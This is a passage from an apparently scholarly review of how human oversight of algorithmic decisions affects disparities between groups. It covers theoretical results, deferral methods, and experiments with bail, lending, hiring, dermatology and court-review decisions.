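| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Because the doctors lean towards their own judgement or the algorithm's, whichever is more accurate for each type, assistance beats both alternatives on average and almost eliminates the gap. But patients of type 2 do worse than they did with unaided doctors. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever assistance beats both the person and the algorithm on average, at least one type does worse than with the person alone. For every type to gain, the algorithm would have to be more accurate than the person for every type, and then adding the person's judgement could only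 make the algorithm's decisions worse. By the same reasoning, at least one type does worse than it would under automation.

The gap itself need not shrink. Donahue and colleagues give an example with three equally common types:

| | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Type 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Type 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
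| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Largest gap | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.845 |

Assistance has the lowest average error and the widest gap, though only slightly. They also prove that one condition rules this out. If the person is more accurate for one of the types with the highest and lowest errors under assistance, and the algorithm is more accurate for the other, the gap under assistance cannot exceed the larger of the gaps that the person and the algorithm each have alone. If the person is better at the type with the highest error, for instance, the algorithm's error there is at least as high as the assisted error, and its error for the other type is at least as low, so the algorithm's gap is at least as wide. In the example, the algorithm is better for both types, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

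All of this assumes that, for each type, assisted decisions are never better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone, or worse than both. In the first example, good review reduced group B's error rate from 30% to 12.5%. If people working alone would have had an error rate above 12.5%, the assumption fails, and the proof that some group must lose no longer holds.

### When the model decides only the cases it is sure of

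Under partial automation, the model decides some cases and a person decides the rest. A group's error rate is their combined mistakes on that group's cases, divided by the total number of cases in the group.

Suppose again that the model would be wrong about 20 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, but it no longer decides the cases it is least confident about.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
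|---|---|---|
| Cases the model decides | 80 | 50 |
| Its mistakes on those | 8 | 12 |
| Cases the person decides | 20 | 50 |
| Mistakes the model would have made on those | 12 | 18 |

If the person is wrong on 30% of the group A cases the model passes on and 40% of the group B cases, the totals are 14 and 32 mistakes, a gap of 18 points. If the person is wrong on 20% of the group B cases instead, group B's total falls to 22 and the gap to 8 points. The person's accuracy matters more for group B because the model passes on more of that group's cases.

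In selective classification, a model declines to decide cases it is uncertain about, which usually makes it more accurate on the rest. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy can fail to improve for the groups that need it most. They tested models on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts in which models often rely on a misleading clue. For example, a model may learn to recognise fluid around the lung by the chest tube used to treat it, and then miss the fluid in untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

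Average accuracy rose in all five tests as the models decided fewer cases. In a test on celebrities' hair colour, accuracy fell for the group with the most errors. In a test on whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. When the model decided half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

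Jones and colleagues explain this by counting the model's confidence as positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong. Passing on uncertain cases removes the values near zero. Suppose these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in one group and on −0.25 in another. The model is right about 84% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it keeps only the cases where its confidence is at least 1, whether right or wrong, its accuracy rises to 96% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. For a broad family of symmetrical curves, they prove that passing on uncertain cases raises the model's accuracy on a group's remaining cases if it was right about that group at least half the time, and lowers it otherwise.

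Training models to minimise error for the group with the highest error, instead of the average error, largely removed the problem. Passing on cases then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires data on group membership, though the model doesn't need it when making decisions.

The study covers only the cases that the model decides itself, so it can't show the gap between groups once people have decided the rest. It also defines each group by a combination of the correct answer and a misleading clue, and only some of these clues are demographic.

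The choice of confidence score also affects how evenly a model keeps cases from different groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that a model keeps an equal share of each group at every threshold only if its confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. In tests on models that classify birds photographed against land or water, with 80% of cases kept, the differences between groups in the share kept were 2.5 to 5.5 times as large with one common score as with another. However, the more even score led to more errors overall.

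### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of how well the person will do. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is unsure about melanomas without pigment, and a doctor who is even worse at recognising them. The model should then decide despite its doubts. Their method, learning to defer, trains the model to minimise the error of the whole system. Let *s* be 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides it. The cost of each case is

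(1 − *s*) × (model's error) + *s* × (person's error) + *s* × (charge for deferring)

The method also adds a penalty for unfairness, which is the average of the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates, multiplied by a chosen weight. The penalty applies to the system's final decisions, so a model can learn to offset a person's bias, for instance by deferring less often on the group that the person treats unfairly. If the person's error were the same in every case, the method would be equivalent to ordinary selective classification.

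Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on the COMPAS data, with race as the group, and on health insurance records, with age as the group. They simulated three kinds of decision-maker: an accurate one who ignored fairness, a strongly biased one, and one who was unreliable about certain people. With the first two, learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than selective classification did. With the biased decision-maker, it deferred at different rates for the two groups. With the unreliable one, it deferred more often on the people that the decision-maker judged well, and the best mixtures of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone.

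The simulated decision-makers had convenient advantages. In the COMPAS test, unlike any real judge, they knew whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which gave them the right answer in those cases. The experiments show that the method can exploit known strengths and weaknesses, but they don't show that real judges' private information would be as useful.

### What has changed since 2018

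Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, replace the fairness penalty with a rule that is mathematically optimal for a stated limit on unfairness. The limit can apply to selection rates or error rates, and a second limit can cap how many cases go to people. The rule estimates how likely each outcome is and how likely the person is to be right. It then picks the best option for each case after adjusting for the limits, sometimes choosing at random in borderline cases. They also show that a penalty added during training, as in the older method, may not keep decisions fair on new data.

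Some researchers design the model together with the rule for when to defer to a person, because a fair model and a fair person do not necessarily make a fair system. Suppose the model and the person are each wrong on 20% of cases in both groups. In group A, the model is wrong on 35% of one half of the cases and 5% of the other, and the person has the opposite pattern. Sending each half to the better decision-maker reduces the error rate to 5%. In group B, both are wrong on 35% of the same half and 5% of the other, so deferring doesn't help and the error rate stays at 20%. The combined system has a 15-point gap between the groups, although neither the model nor the person has a gap alone.

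Madras and colleagues' method also needs to know each person's group at the time of the decision. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*. They train a separate model for each group, and another network decides from the image which models to use and whether to consult a clinician. On four sets of medical images, the system scored 1.1 to 3.6 points higher than a version of the older method on a 100-point measure that combines accuracy with equality between groups. They also prove that the gap between groups is no larger than the gap that would remain if every case went to the best available decision-maker, plus an allowance for cases sent to the wrong one. Choosing well therefore can't remove a gap if no available model or clinician is accurate for one of the groups.

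The clinicians in this test were simulated too. They made mistakes at random, and their accuracy differed between groups in only one of the four sets, so the results provide little evidence about biased clinicians. Fairness is also still optional in this field. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a newer deferral method and acknowledges that it includes no explicit fairness constraint.

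Other recent methods control errors separately for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes one that keeps every group's error rate on automated answers within a set limit. A group for which the model makes more errors then receives fewer automated answers. This is a disadvantage if people in that group must instead wait a long time or go without service, but it is an advantage if a careful expert handles their cases.

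Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that a person's accuracy changes with the cases the model sends them, although all these deferral methods treat it as fixed. They first showed that three standard deferral methods pass on a disproportionate share of whichever kind of case is rare in the training data. In a set of chest X-rays, the methods deferred 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

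They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When half of the images were smooth, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, this fell to 62%. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were the majority. After a long run of identical answers, participants seem to have expected a change and switched to the wrong answer.

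The experiment varied the mix of correct answers, not the demographic mix, and its participants were not experts. But if the cases a model defers from one group are mostly high-risk, a reviewer's past accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases may not reliably predict how many mistakes the reviewer will make on that group.

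## Laboratory experiments with members of the public

Laboratory experiments study real people rather than the simulated decision-makers used in most tests of deferral methods. Researchers usually choose at random which participants see a model's output, then compare the two groups' answers on the same cases. The experiments below all include unaided decisions, unlike Gillis and colleagues' experiment with maths scores.

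### Different responses to the same score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants from a pool of 500 real felony cases and gave each one a risk from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. More accurate predictions earned more money. Courts had released all 500 defendants, so the researchers knew how each case had turned out.

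Some participants also saw a risk model's prediction. The model used only the defendant's age, type of offence, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The participants saw all of this information, plus the defendant's race and gender.

| | Accuracy score (maximum 1) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Assisted | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

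The accuracy score is one minus the squared error, so answering 50% every time would score 0.75. Unaided participants scored only slightly higher. Seeing the model's predictions improved participants' accuracy, but only 24% of those who saw them did better than the model.

For the false positive rate, any prediction above 50% counts as a flag. Among assisted participants, the rate was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. It was also higher for Black defendants when participants were unaided and when the model was used alone. For both races, seeing the score moved participants about 39% of the way from the unaided rate to the model's. The racial gap under assistance was therefore roughly three-fifths of the unaided gap plus two-fifths of the model's, which placed it between the two, as in Gillis and colleagues' theory.

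Participants used the risk score differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured the score's influence as the fraction of the gap between the average unaided prediction and the score that assisted participants moved. For example, if unaided participants put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50% and assisted participants say 42%, the influence is 0.6. The influence was about 0.6 for both races when the score was lower than the unaided prediction, but when the score was higher, it was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

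In percentage points, the difference is small. Higher scores raised predictions by an average of 7.7 points for Black defendants and 6.4 points for white defendants. A more cautious analysis that first averages the predictions for each defendant gives 7.5 and 6.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants also went above the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29% and 37% respectively. Once Green and Chen accounted for age, criminal record and type of offence, race no longer predicted these departures. Participants seem to have raised their estimates for people with many prior convictions, although the score had already taken those convictions into account. Black defendants had more of them on average, so counting them twice affected Black defendants more. Race still helped predict how much a higher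 score raised participants' estimates.

Participants were poor judges of when to trust the model. Those who felt more confident made less accurate predictions, and participants' ratings of the model's fairness were unrelated to its racial gap in false positives on the cases they had seen.

### A score can make risk matter more

A judge must weigh a defendant's liberty as well as predict risk, and a score that draws attention to risk might change how the judge balances the two. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this on 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Half saw a numerical risk score without a recommended action.

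About three-quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions, and the rest predicted risk. The researchers used the average prediction about each person to estimate the risk that the decision-makers perceived. Asking the same participants to do both tasks would have made all of them think about risk, even those who saw no score.

In the bail task, the score improved predictions and lowered the detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%. The false positive rate also fell, from 26.9% to 24.4%. The detention rate fell more for White defendants, from 38.7% to 35.9%, than for Black defendants, from 47.7% to 45.5%. Green and Chen report that the racial gap in detention grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, although the averages for the two groups imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6.

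Part of the reason is that the score changed how participants turned perceived risk into a decision. Let *r* be the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that *r* is 3 for a risk of 30%. The researchers' estimates of the log-odds of detention (the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release) were

without the score: −2.74 + 0.60*r*

with the score: −3.88 + 0.87*r*

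With the score, the chance of detention fell from roughly 28% to 22% at a perceived risk of 30%, and rose from about 70% to 79% at a perceived risk of 60%. The effect switched from lowering detention to raising it at a perceived risk of about 42%. Participants perceived more risk in Black defendants on average, and because the score made detention depend more strongly on perceived risk, the same difference in perceived risk produced a larger difference in detention.

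The researchers then simulated decisions in which the score changed only participants' estimates of risk, and the racial gap in detention was 5.6 points. It rose to 7.5 points when they added the change in how participants weighed risk. These figures differ from the observed gaps because they are simulated, but they show how a score can widen a disparity even if people apply the same rule to both races. Participants seemed unaware that they were weighing risk differently, since those who had seen a score expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk.

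In the loans task, by contrast, the score lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants rejected about as many applications as before, because they had become more cautious. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had a 9% chance of rejection without the score and a 19% chance with it. The loan data did not record race, so the experiment could not measure the effect on racial gaps. The added caution would tend to hurt low-income applicants, whom such loans are meant to help.

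### When the model is biased

Unlike those two experiments, *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) varied how biased the model was, using two models built from the same data. The researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers to act as travel agents and bid for one-night stays at real Airbnb listings in New York City. After excluding inattentive participants, they analysed the bids of 459 people.

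Each host had a hidden asking price. Participants earned nothing if they bid below it, and a successful bid earned them more the lower it was, so they had to guess the asking price as accurately as possible. The profiles included the host's race and a photograph of someone of that race. Black hosts in the data charged less on average than white hosts ($135 compared with $162), even for similar listings.

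One group of participants saw no predictions. The others saw the asking prices predicted by either a low-bias or a high-bias model, with or without an explanation. The researchers had constrained the low-bias model so that its predictions were distributed almost identically for Black and white hosts. They did not constrain the high-bias model in this way, so it could reproduce the price difference.

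The measure of disparity was the average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to white hosts, as a share of the client's budget. Unaided participants bid about equally to both groups. The median gap against Black hosts was 0.4% of the budget with the low-bias model and 8.2% with the high-bias model. Some of that could reflect other differences between the listings, so each participant also bid on a pair of very similar listings whose hosts were of different races. The gaps for these pairs were 0.8% with the low-bias model and 3.2% ($6.40 on a $200 budget) with the high-bias model.

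Users of the high-bias model were still less biased than the model. Letting people decide with the model's help therefore produced a smaller gap than automation would have, but a larger gap than letting them decide without it. The participants resemble the evaluator in Gillis and colleagues' theory who underestimates a real difference and then learns about it. Their pay rewarded them for using the information, even though it led them to offer similar hosts different amounts because of race.

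The effect did not last. Participants made ten bids with the model and then ten without it, and the groups did not differ significantly in the second set. Wang and colleagues point out that ten bids may be too few for people to learn a pattern, and that participants got no feedback on whether the model was right.

A 2025 résumé-screening experiment at the University of Washington, *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested recommendations from biased language models. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people working without AI selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a race-biased model made recommendations, they selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. That figure is a maximum, not an average, but it shows how large a gap a model can create among people who otherwise select at equal rates. Such bias is realistic, as *BiasLab* also cites work by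 Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening résumés favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases.

### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops a biased model from causing discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Unlike the other experiments, this one recruited professionals. It asked 1,411 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a simulated job or loan.

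The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and had played a game in which they received money, which was then tripled, and chose how much to return. Each professional then picked one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The professionals in human resources earned more if an applicant they hired had solved more sums, and those in banking earned more if an applicant they lent to had returned more money.

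About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a group-blind model, which the researchers called fair. The rest saw grades from a group-aware model that included gender and nationality. This model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers measured discrimination as the effect of an applicant's gender or nationality on the chance of selection, after allowing for age, education, income and an interview score.

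Unaided professionals favoured women and Germans. With the group-blind model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias did not. The group-aware model's bias towards men reversed the professionals' preference for women, and with this model they also discriminated against Italians. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, although the published results don't compare the amount of discrimination with what the model would have produced alone.

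The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. They were no more likely to follow the group-blind model than the group-aware one, and their stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices equally in all three conditions. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer account of the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude that human and algorithmic biases can "intersect rather than cancel each other out".

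The gender result fits poorly with Gillis and colleagues' theory, in which a group-blind prediction does not change an evaluator's bias. One possible reason is that the professionals received more than a prediction. The researchers told them that relying on the group-blind model would ensure that they did not discriminate, and gave them a table of the model's preferences that listed gender and nationality as irrelevant. This information may have influenced people who would still have considered gender or nationality if they had seen only a grade.

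### Explanations as a remedy

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the group-aware model as readily as others followed the fair one, even though they knew that relying on it could lead them to discriminate and could see how much gender and nationality had added to or taken from each applicant's grade. This suggests that explaining a model's reasoning may not help people resist its bias.

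In the bidding experiment, explanations widened the gap. They coloured features of a listing red if they raised the predicted price and blue if they lowered it, with darker shades for larger effects. With the high-bias model, the explanations showed a Black host's race as lowering the predicted price. Across both models, explanations increased the median gap from 1.1% of the budget to 2.3%, and from zero to 3.6% in the pairs of similar listings. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants took the explanations as evidence that the model had found a hidden pattern in the data. This market did contain such a pattern, and participants could profit from it.

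Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried a different kind of explanation, a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was, which ethnic group it disadvantaged and which features contributed. They asked 48 people, recruited online, to grant or deny parole to candidates based on the COMPAS data. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white candidates, and to men and women, so that a fair decision-maker would have no reason to treat the groups differently. Every participant decided some cases unaided, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and the chart.

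The researchers created the recommendations and charts themselves rather than using a real model. For every combination of race, sex and later offending, half the recommendations were to grant parole and half were to deny it, so the advice was unbiased but no more accurate than a coin toss. The figures in the charts were random.

The researchers measured bias as the difference between each participant's results for two groups, ignoring its direction. For ethnicity, the average gap in the share of people denied parole fell from 27.1 points in unaided decisions to 18.8 with recommendations and 14.4 with both recommendations and charts. For sex, it fell from 22.9 to 18.8 and then 11.7. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants rated the usability of the version with charts at 65 out of 100, compared with 76 for the unaided version.

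However, participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and a gap measured this way shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Suppose someone judges four Black and four white candidates, and has a 60% chance of being right about each, regardless of race. Chance alone will usually make this person more accurate for one group, by an average of about 27 percentage points. With sixteen candidates in each group, the average falls to about 14. The table compares these figures with the gaps in accuracy that Daish and colleagues report.

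| | Unaided | Recommendations | Recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by ethnicity (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance, with no bias (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance would account for most of the apparent improvement. The researchers say a simulation they ran before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the figures in the table suggest there was one. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations reduce bias.

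Even if the parole study's result is sound, it doesn't contradict the bidding experiment. The bidding explanations described how race affected prices, which gave participants a reason to bid less to Black hosts, whereas the parole charts described the AI's unfairness to a group, which gave participants a reason to distrust it. The parole recommendations also contained no bias for participants to adopt, while the high-bias bidding model's predictions did. The bidding experiment's main comparison was between people who had a model's explanations and people who had only its predictions, but the parole study's clearest differences are between explained advice and no advice. A warning might make people more careful about how they treat different groups without enabling them to find and correct a biased model's mistakes.

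### From the laboratory to real decisions

Random assignment lets researchers establish that seeing a model's output caused a change in people's decisions. Researchers can also choose how biased a model is and keep everything else the same, which no court or employer could reasonably do. They can also choose cases whose outcomes they already know, so Green and Chen could count false positives for unaided people, assisted people and the model on the same defendants, without the missing outcomes that make automation hard to evaluate in a real court. To do this, they had to leave out every defendant whom a judge had detained.

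However, the participants had little information that the model lacked. The profiles in the bail experiments contained the model's inputs and little else apart from race and gender. A judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo (examples from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) and could use such details to correct some of the model's errors. But fatigue or a defendant's manner can also sway a judge. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often experienced people override a model for good reason, and they provide little evidence about which groups would benefit.

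Race was also less noticeable than in a courtroom, because participants in the 2019 experiment read that a defendant was Black or white but did not see a face or a name. Green and Chen think real judges might therefore show larger racial differences in how they respond to scores. But they also cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could, so judges may give scores less weight than online workers do.

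Nobody in these experiments had to answer for a decision. A travel agent who bid badly lost a few cents, and no defendant went to jail or committed a crime because of what a participant chose. The fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, which could make a judge follow a recommendation to detain, was largely absent, as were the demands of an employer. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their professionals after the experiment and found that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model.

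## Experiments with doctors, judges and other professionals on test cases

Doctors and judges have training that most online participants lack, so they may have better reasons to override a model. In the experiments below, professionals or trainees judged prepared cases with and without a model's output. Comparing assisted decisions with automated ones also requires a score for the model alone on the same task, which only some of the researchers measured.

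### Skin disease on light and dark skin

A model that is equally accurate for two groups can still help one of them more. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, along with trainees and other physicians. The study used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases, and about a third of the photographs showed dark skin. For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. If the model's answer differed, the doctor could make it the leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it.

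The model classified each photograph as one of eight diseases or as "other". The eight diseases accounted for most of the photographs, and for these the model was correct on about 56% of the images of light skin and 58% of those of dark skin.

The table shows how often a doctor's leading diagnosis was correct. Groh and colleagues report the overall averages and the gaps. The figures for each skin tone are approximate because they are calculated from those numbers and the share of images that showed dark skin.

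| | All images | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-care doctors, unaided | 13% | 14% | 11% | 3 |
| Primary-care doctors, assisted | 22% | 25% | 17% | 8 |
| Dermatologists, unaided | 27% | 29% | 24% | 5 |
| Dermatologists, assisted | 36% | 38% | 32% | 6 |

With the model's help, primary-care doctors' accuracy rose by about 10.6 points on images of light skin and 5.6 points on images of dark skin, and the accuracy gap between the two more than doubled. Since 68% of the images showed light skin, the average gain was 0.68 × 10.6 + 0.32 × 5.6, or 9 points.

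The model's accuracy can't explain this, because it was about the same for both skin tones. Either primary-care doctors accepted fewer of its correct suggestions on dark skin, or more of those suggestions came on images they had already diagnosed correctly. Groh and colleagues favour the first explanation. A suggestion prompts doctors to consider a disease they cannot rule out, and primary-care doctors may not know what they can rule out on dark skin. Two-thirds of the primary-care doctors said they had not had enough training in diagnosing non-white patients, compared with one-third of dermatologists.

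The small increase in the dermatologists' gap was not statistically significant. Groh and colleagues also used a broader measure, counting an answer as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere on the doctor's final list. On that measure, the primary-care doctors' gap again grew by 5 points, while the estimates imply that the dermatologists' gap shrank by about 3. The difference between the two kinds of doctor was statistically significant only on this measure, so the evidence that expertise prevents the gap from widening is fairly weak.

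When the model was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion less than 2% of the time.

Groh and colleagues also scored the model alone, and automation would have left an accuracy gap of 2 points in favour of dark skin. But the model chose among nine labels while the doctors could name any disease, so the researchers declined to compare their accuracy. A model used alone would also be shown many diseases outside its nine labels.

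If we nevertheless take the scores at face value, they fit Donahue and colleagues' theory. For both skin tones, assisted primary-care doctors were more accurate than unaided ones and less accurate than the model. But the accuracy gap between skin tones was wider for assisted doctors than for either unaided doctors or the model. The theory's guarantee that this won't happen doesn't apply when the model is more accurate than unaided doctors for both groups, as it was here.

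The doctors had only a photograph, and could not examine the patient or see a medical history. Evidence about unaided doctors is also limited. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched 3,724 articles and found only 16 that met their criteria for comparing the accuracy of doctors or medical students on lighter and darker skin.

### A fairness test of the tool alone

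Testing a model for equal accuracy before giving it to professionals would not have revealed the problem that Groh and colleagues found. A recent study of court paperwork has this limitation. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for debt cases in Los Angeles, where a company that has bought a debt can win by default if the defendant doesn't respond. Only 6% of defendants in the city's debt collection cases respond, so the outcome depends heavily on court staff, who spend about four minutes checking each case. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

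The tool uses a language model to recommend whether to mark each of seven legal requirements as satisfied, and quotes the relevant passages from the case files. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, and scored the tool alone on the same cases. The correct answers came from trained research assistants, three of whom had reviewed each case.

| Requirement | Unaided | Assisted | Tool alone |
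|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the debt is too old | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |
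| Average | 88% | 94% | 93% |

This is one of the few experiments that allow a direct comparison of the tool alone, unaided review and assisted review. Assisted students did better than the tool on six of the seven requirements, but the advantage was small and not statistically significant. They did clearly better than unaided reviewers.

Accuracy alone does not always show who benefits from assistance. For the last requirement, assistance raised accuracy by only a point, but students with the tool caught 17 of the 18 requests that were inconsistent with the complaint, while unaided students caught 11. Students with the tool also rejected a few more valid requests. This pattern favours defendants, who might otherwise be ordered to pay too much.

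Worledge and colleagues then tested whether accuracy depended on the defendant's apparent race or gender. They made eight versions of each of 155 cases by replacing the defendant's name throughout the files with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men. The largest average difference in accuracy between groups was 0.76 percentage points, and a statistical test showed that every difference was smaller than two points.

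That test covered only the tool. The researchers do not report the students' accuracy by defendants' race or gender, so the result doesn't show that assisted review treats groups equally. The students could have accepted a correct recommendation more readily for one group than another, as the primary-care doctors may have done for patients with dark skin. The test changed only names, and Worledge and colleagues note that addresses and spending patterns might still bias the tool. The test also did not count missed defects and false alarms separately.

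The participants were students who were new to this work. They had up to ten minutes for each case and a checklist that the court does not normally use. Court staff have more experience but less time, so they might rely on the tool more or less than the students did.

Gaudeul and colleagues, whose experiment with human resources and banking professionals appeared in the previous section, also scored their models alone. The group-blind models were right about 84.5% of applicants, and the group-aware models about 91% in hiring and 92% in banking. Removing gender and nationality therefore lowered accuracy by around 7 percentage points. But these scores measure how well the models predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30%, while the professionals had to choose between two applicants, so the scores can't show whether the professionals' overrides made decisions more or less accurate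 than automation would have been.

### Similar gains for different patients

Assistance does not always help one group more. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half the doctors saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with both actors reading the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4, a language model.

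| | White man | Black woman | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 |
| After advice | 65% | 80% | 15 |

Doctors were more accurate for the Black woman both before and after the advice, and accuracy rose by about 18 points for each patient. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' decisions. Goh and colleagues suggest that their participants may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that this bias may not be consistent.

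The advice itself was unlikely to introduce a gap. Every doctor read the same prepared answers on the first two questions, and could question GPT-4 themselves on the other two. The researchers also checked that GPT-4's suggestions did not change with the patient's stated race or gender. The experiment mainly tested whether doctors responded differently to the same advice, and found no sign that they did.

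With only 25 doctors per patient and one medical case, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Race and gender changed together, so opposite effects of the two could have cancelled out.

Goh and colleagues do not report an accuracy score for GPT-4 alone, so they can't say whether automation would have produced a smaller or larger gap. Such a score might not have stayed accurate, because by May 2024 the same prompts sometimes led the model to recommend an urgent stress test instead of the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department.

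Radiologists' results by patient age show a similar pattern. In 2026, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* compared how well radiologists distinguished cancers with and without AI, using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless finding. With AI, it rose from 0.906 to 0.946 for patients under 50 and from 0.911 to 0.953 for older patients. The gap between the age groups was tiny and barely changed. The comparison by age does not include the AI alone, so it shows only the effect of assisting radiologists.

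Many studies of assisted doctors don't report results by patient group. For five of the products approved in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists studies in which AI improved doctors' performance, but no results by patients' sex or age. In any of these studies, an average improvement like the one for primary-care doctors in Groh and colleagues' experiment could hide a widening gap between patient groups.

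### Recommending an action or describing a risk

The effect of biased advice can depend on its wording. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public to respond to calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each participant read eight call summaries, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

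The researchers randomly varied whether each man was white or Black, and whether the summary described him as Muslim or didn't mention religion. Some participants saw no AI advice. The others saw advice from a biased or an unbiased language model, worded as either a recommendation or a warning. The recommendation said that the model "thinks you should call for police help", while the warning said only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. The model gave a warning in exactly the cases where it would otherwise have recommended the police, so both wordings conveyed the same output.

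The researchers deliberately biased GPT-2, an older language model, by training it on 2,000 short example sentences. The biased model was much more likely to suggest calling the police if a man was Black or Muslim.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference, and a higher ratio means participants were more likely to call the police on Black or Muslim men. For example, if clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of Black men.

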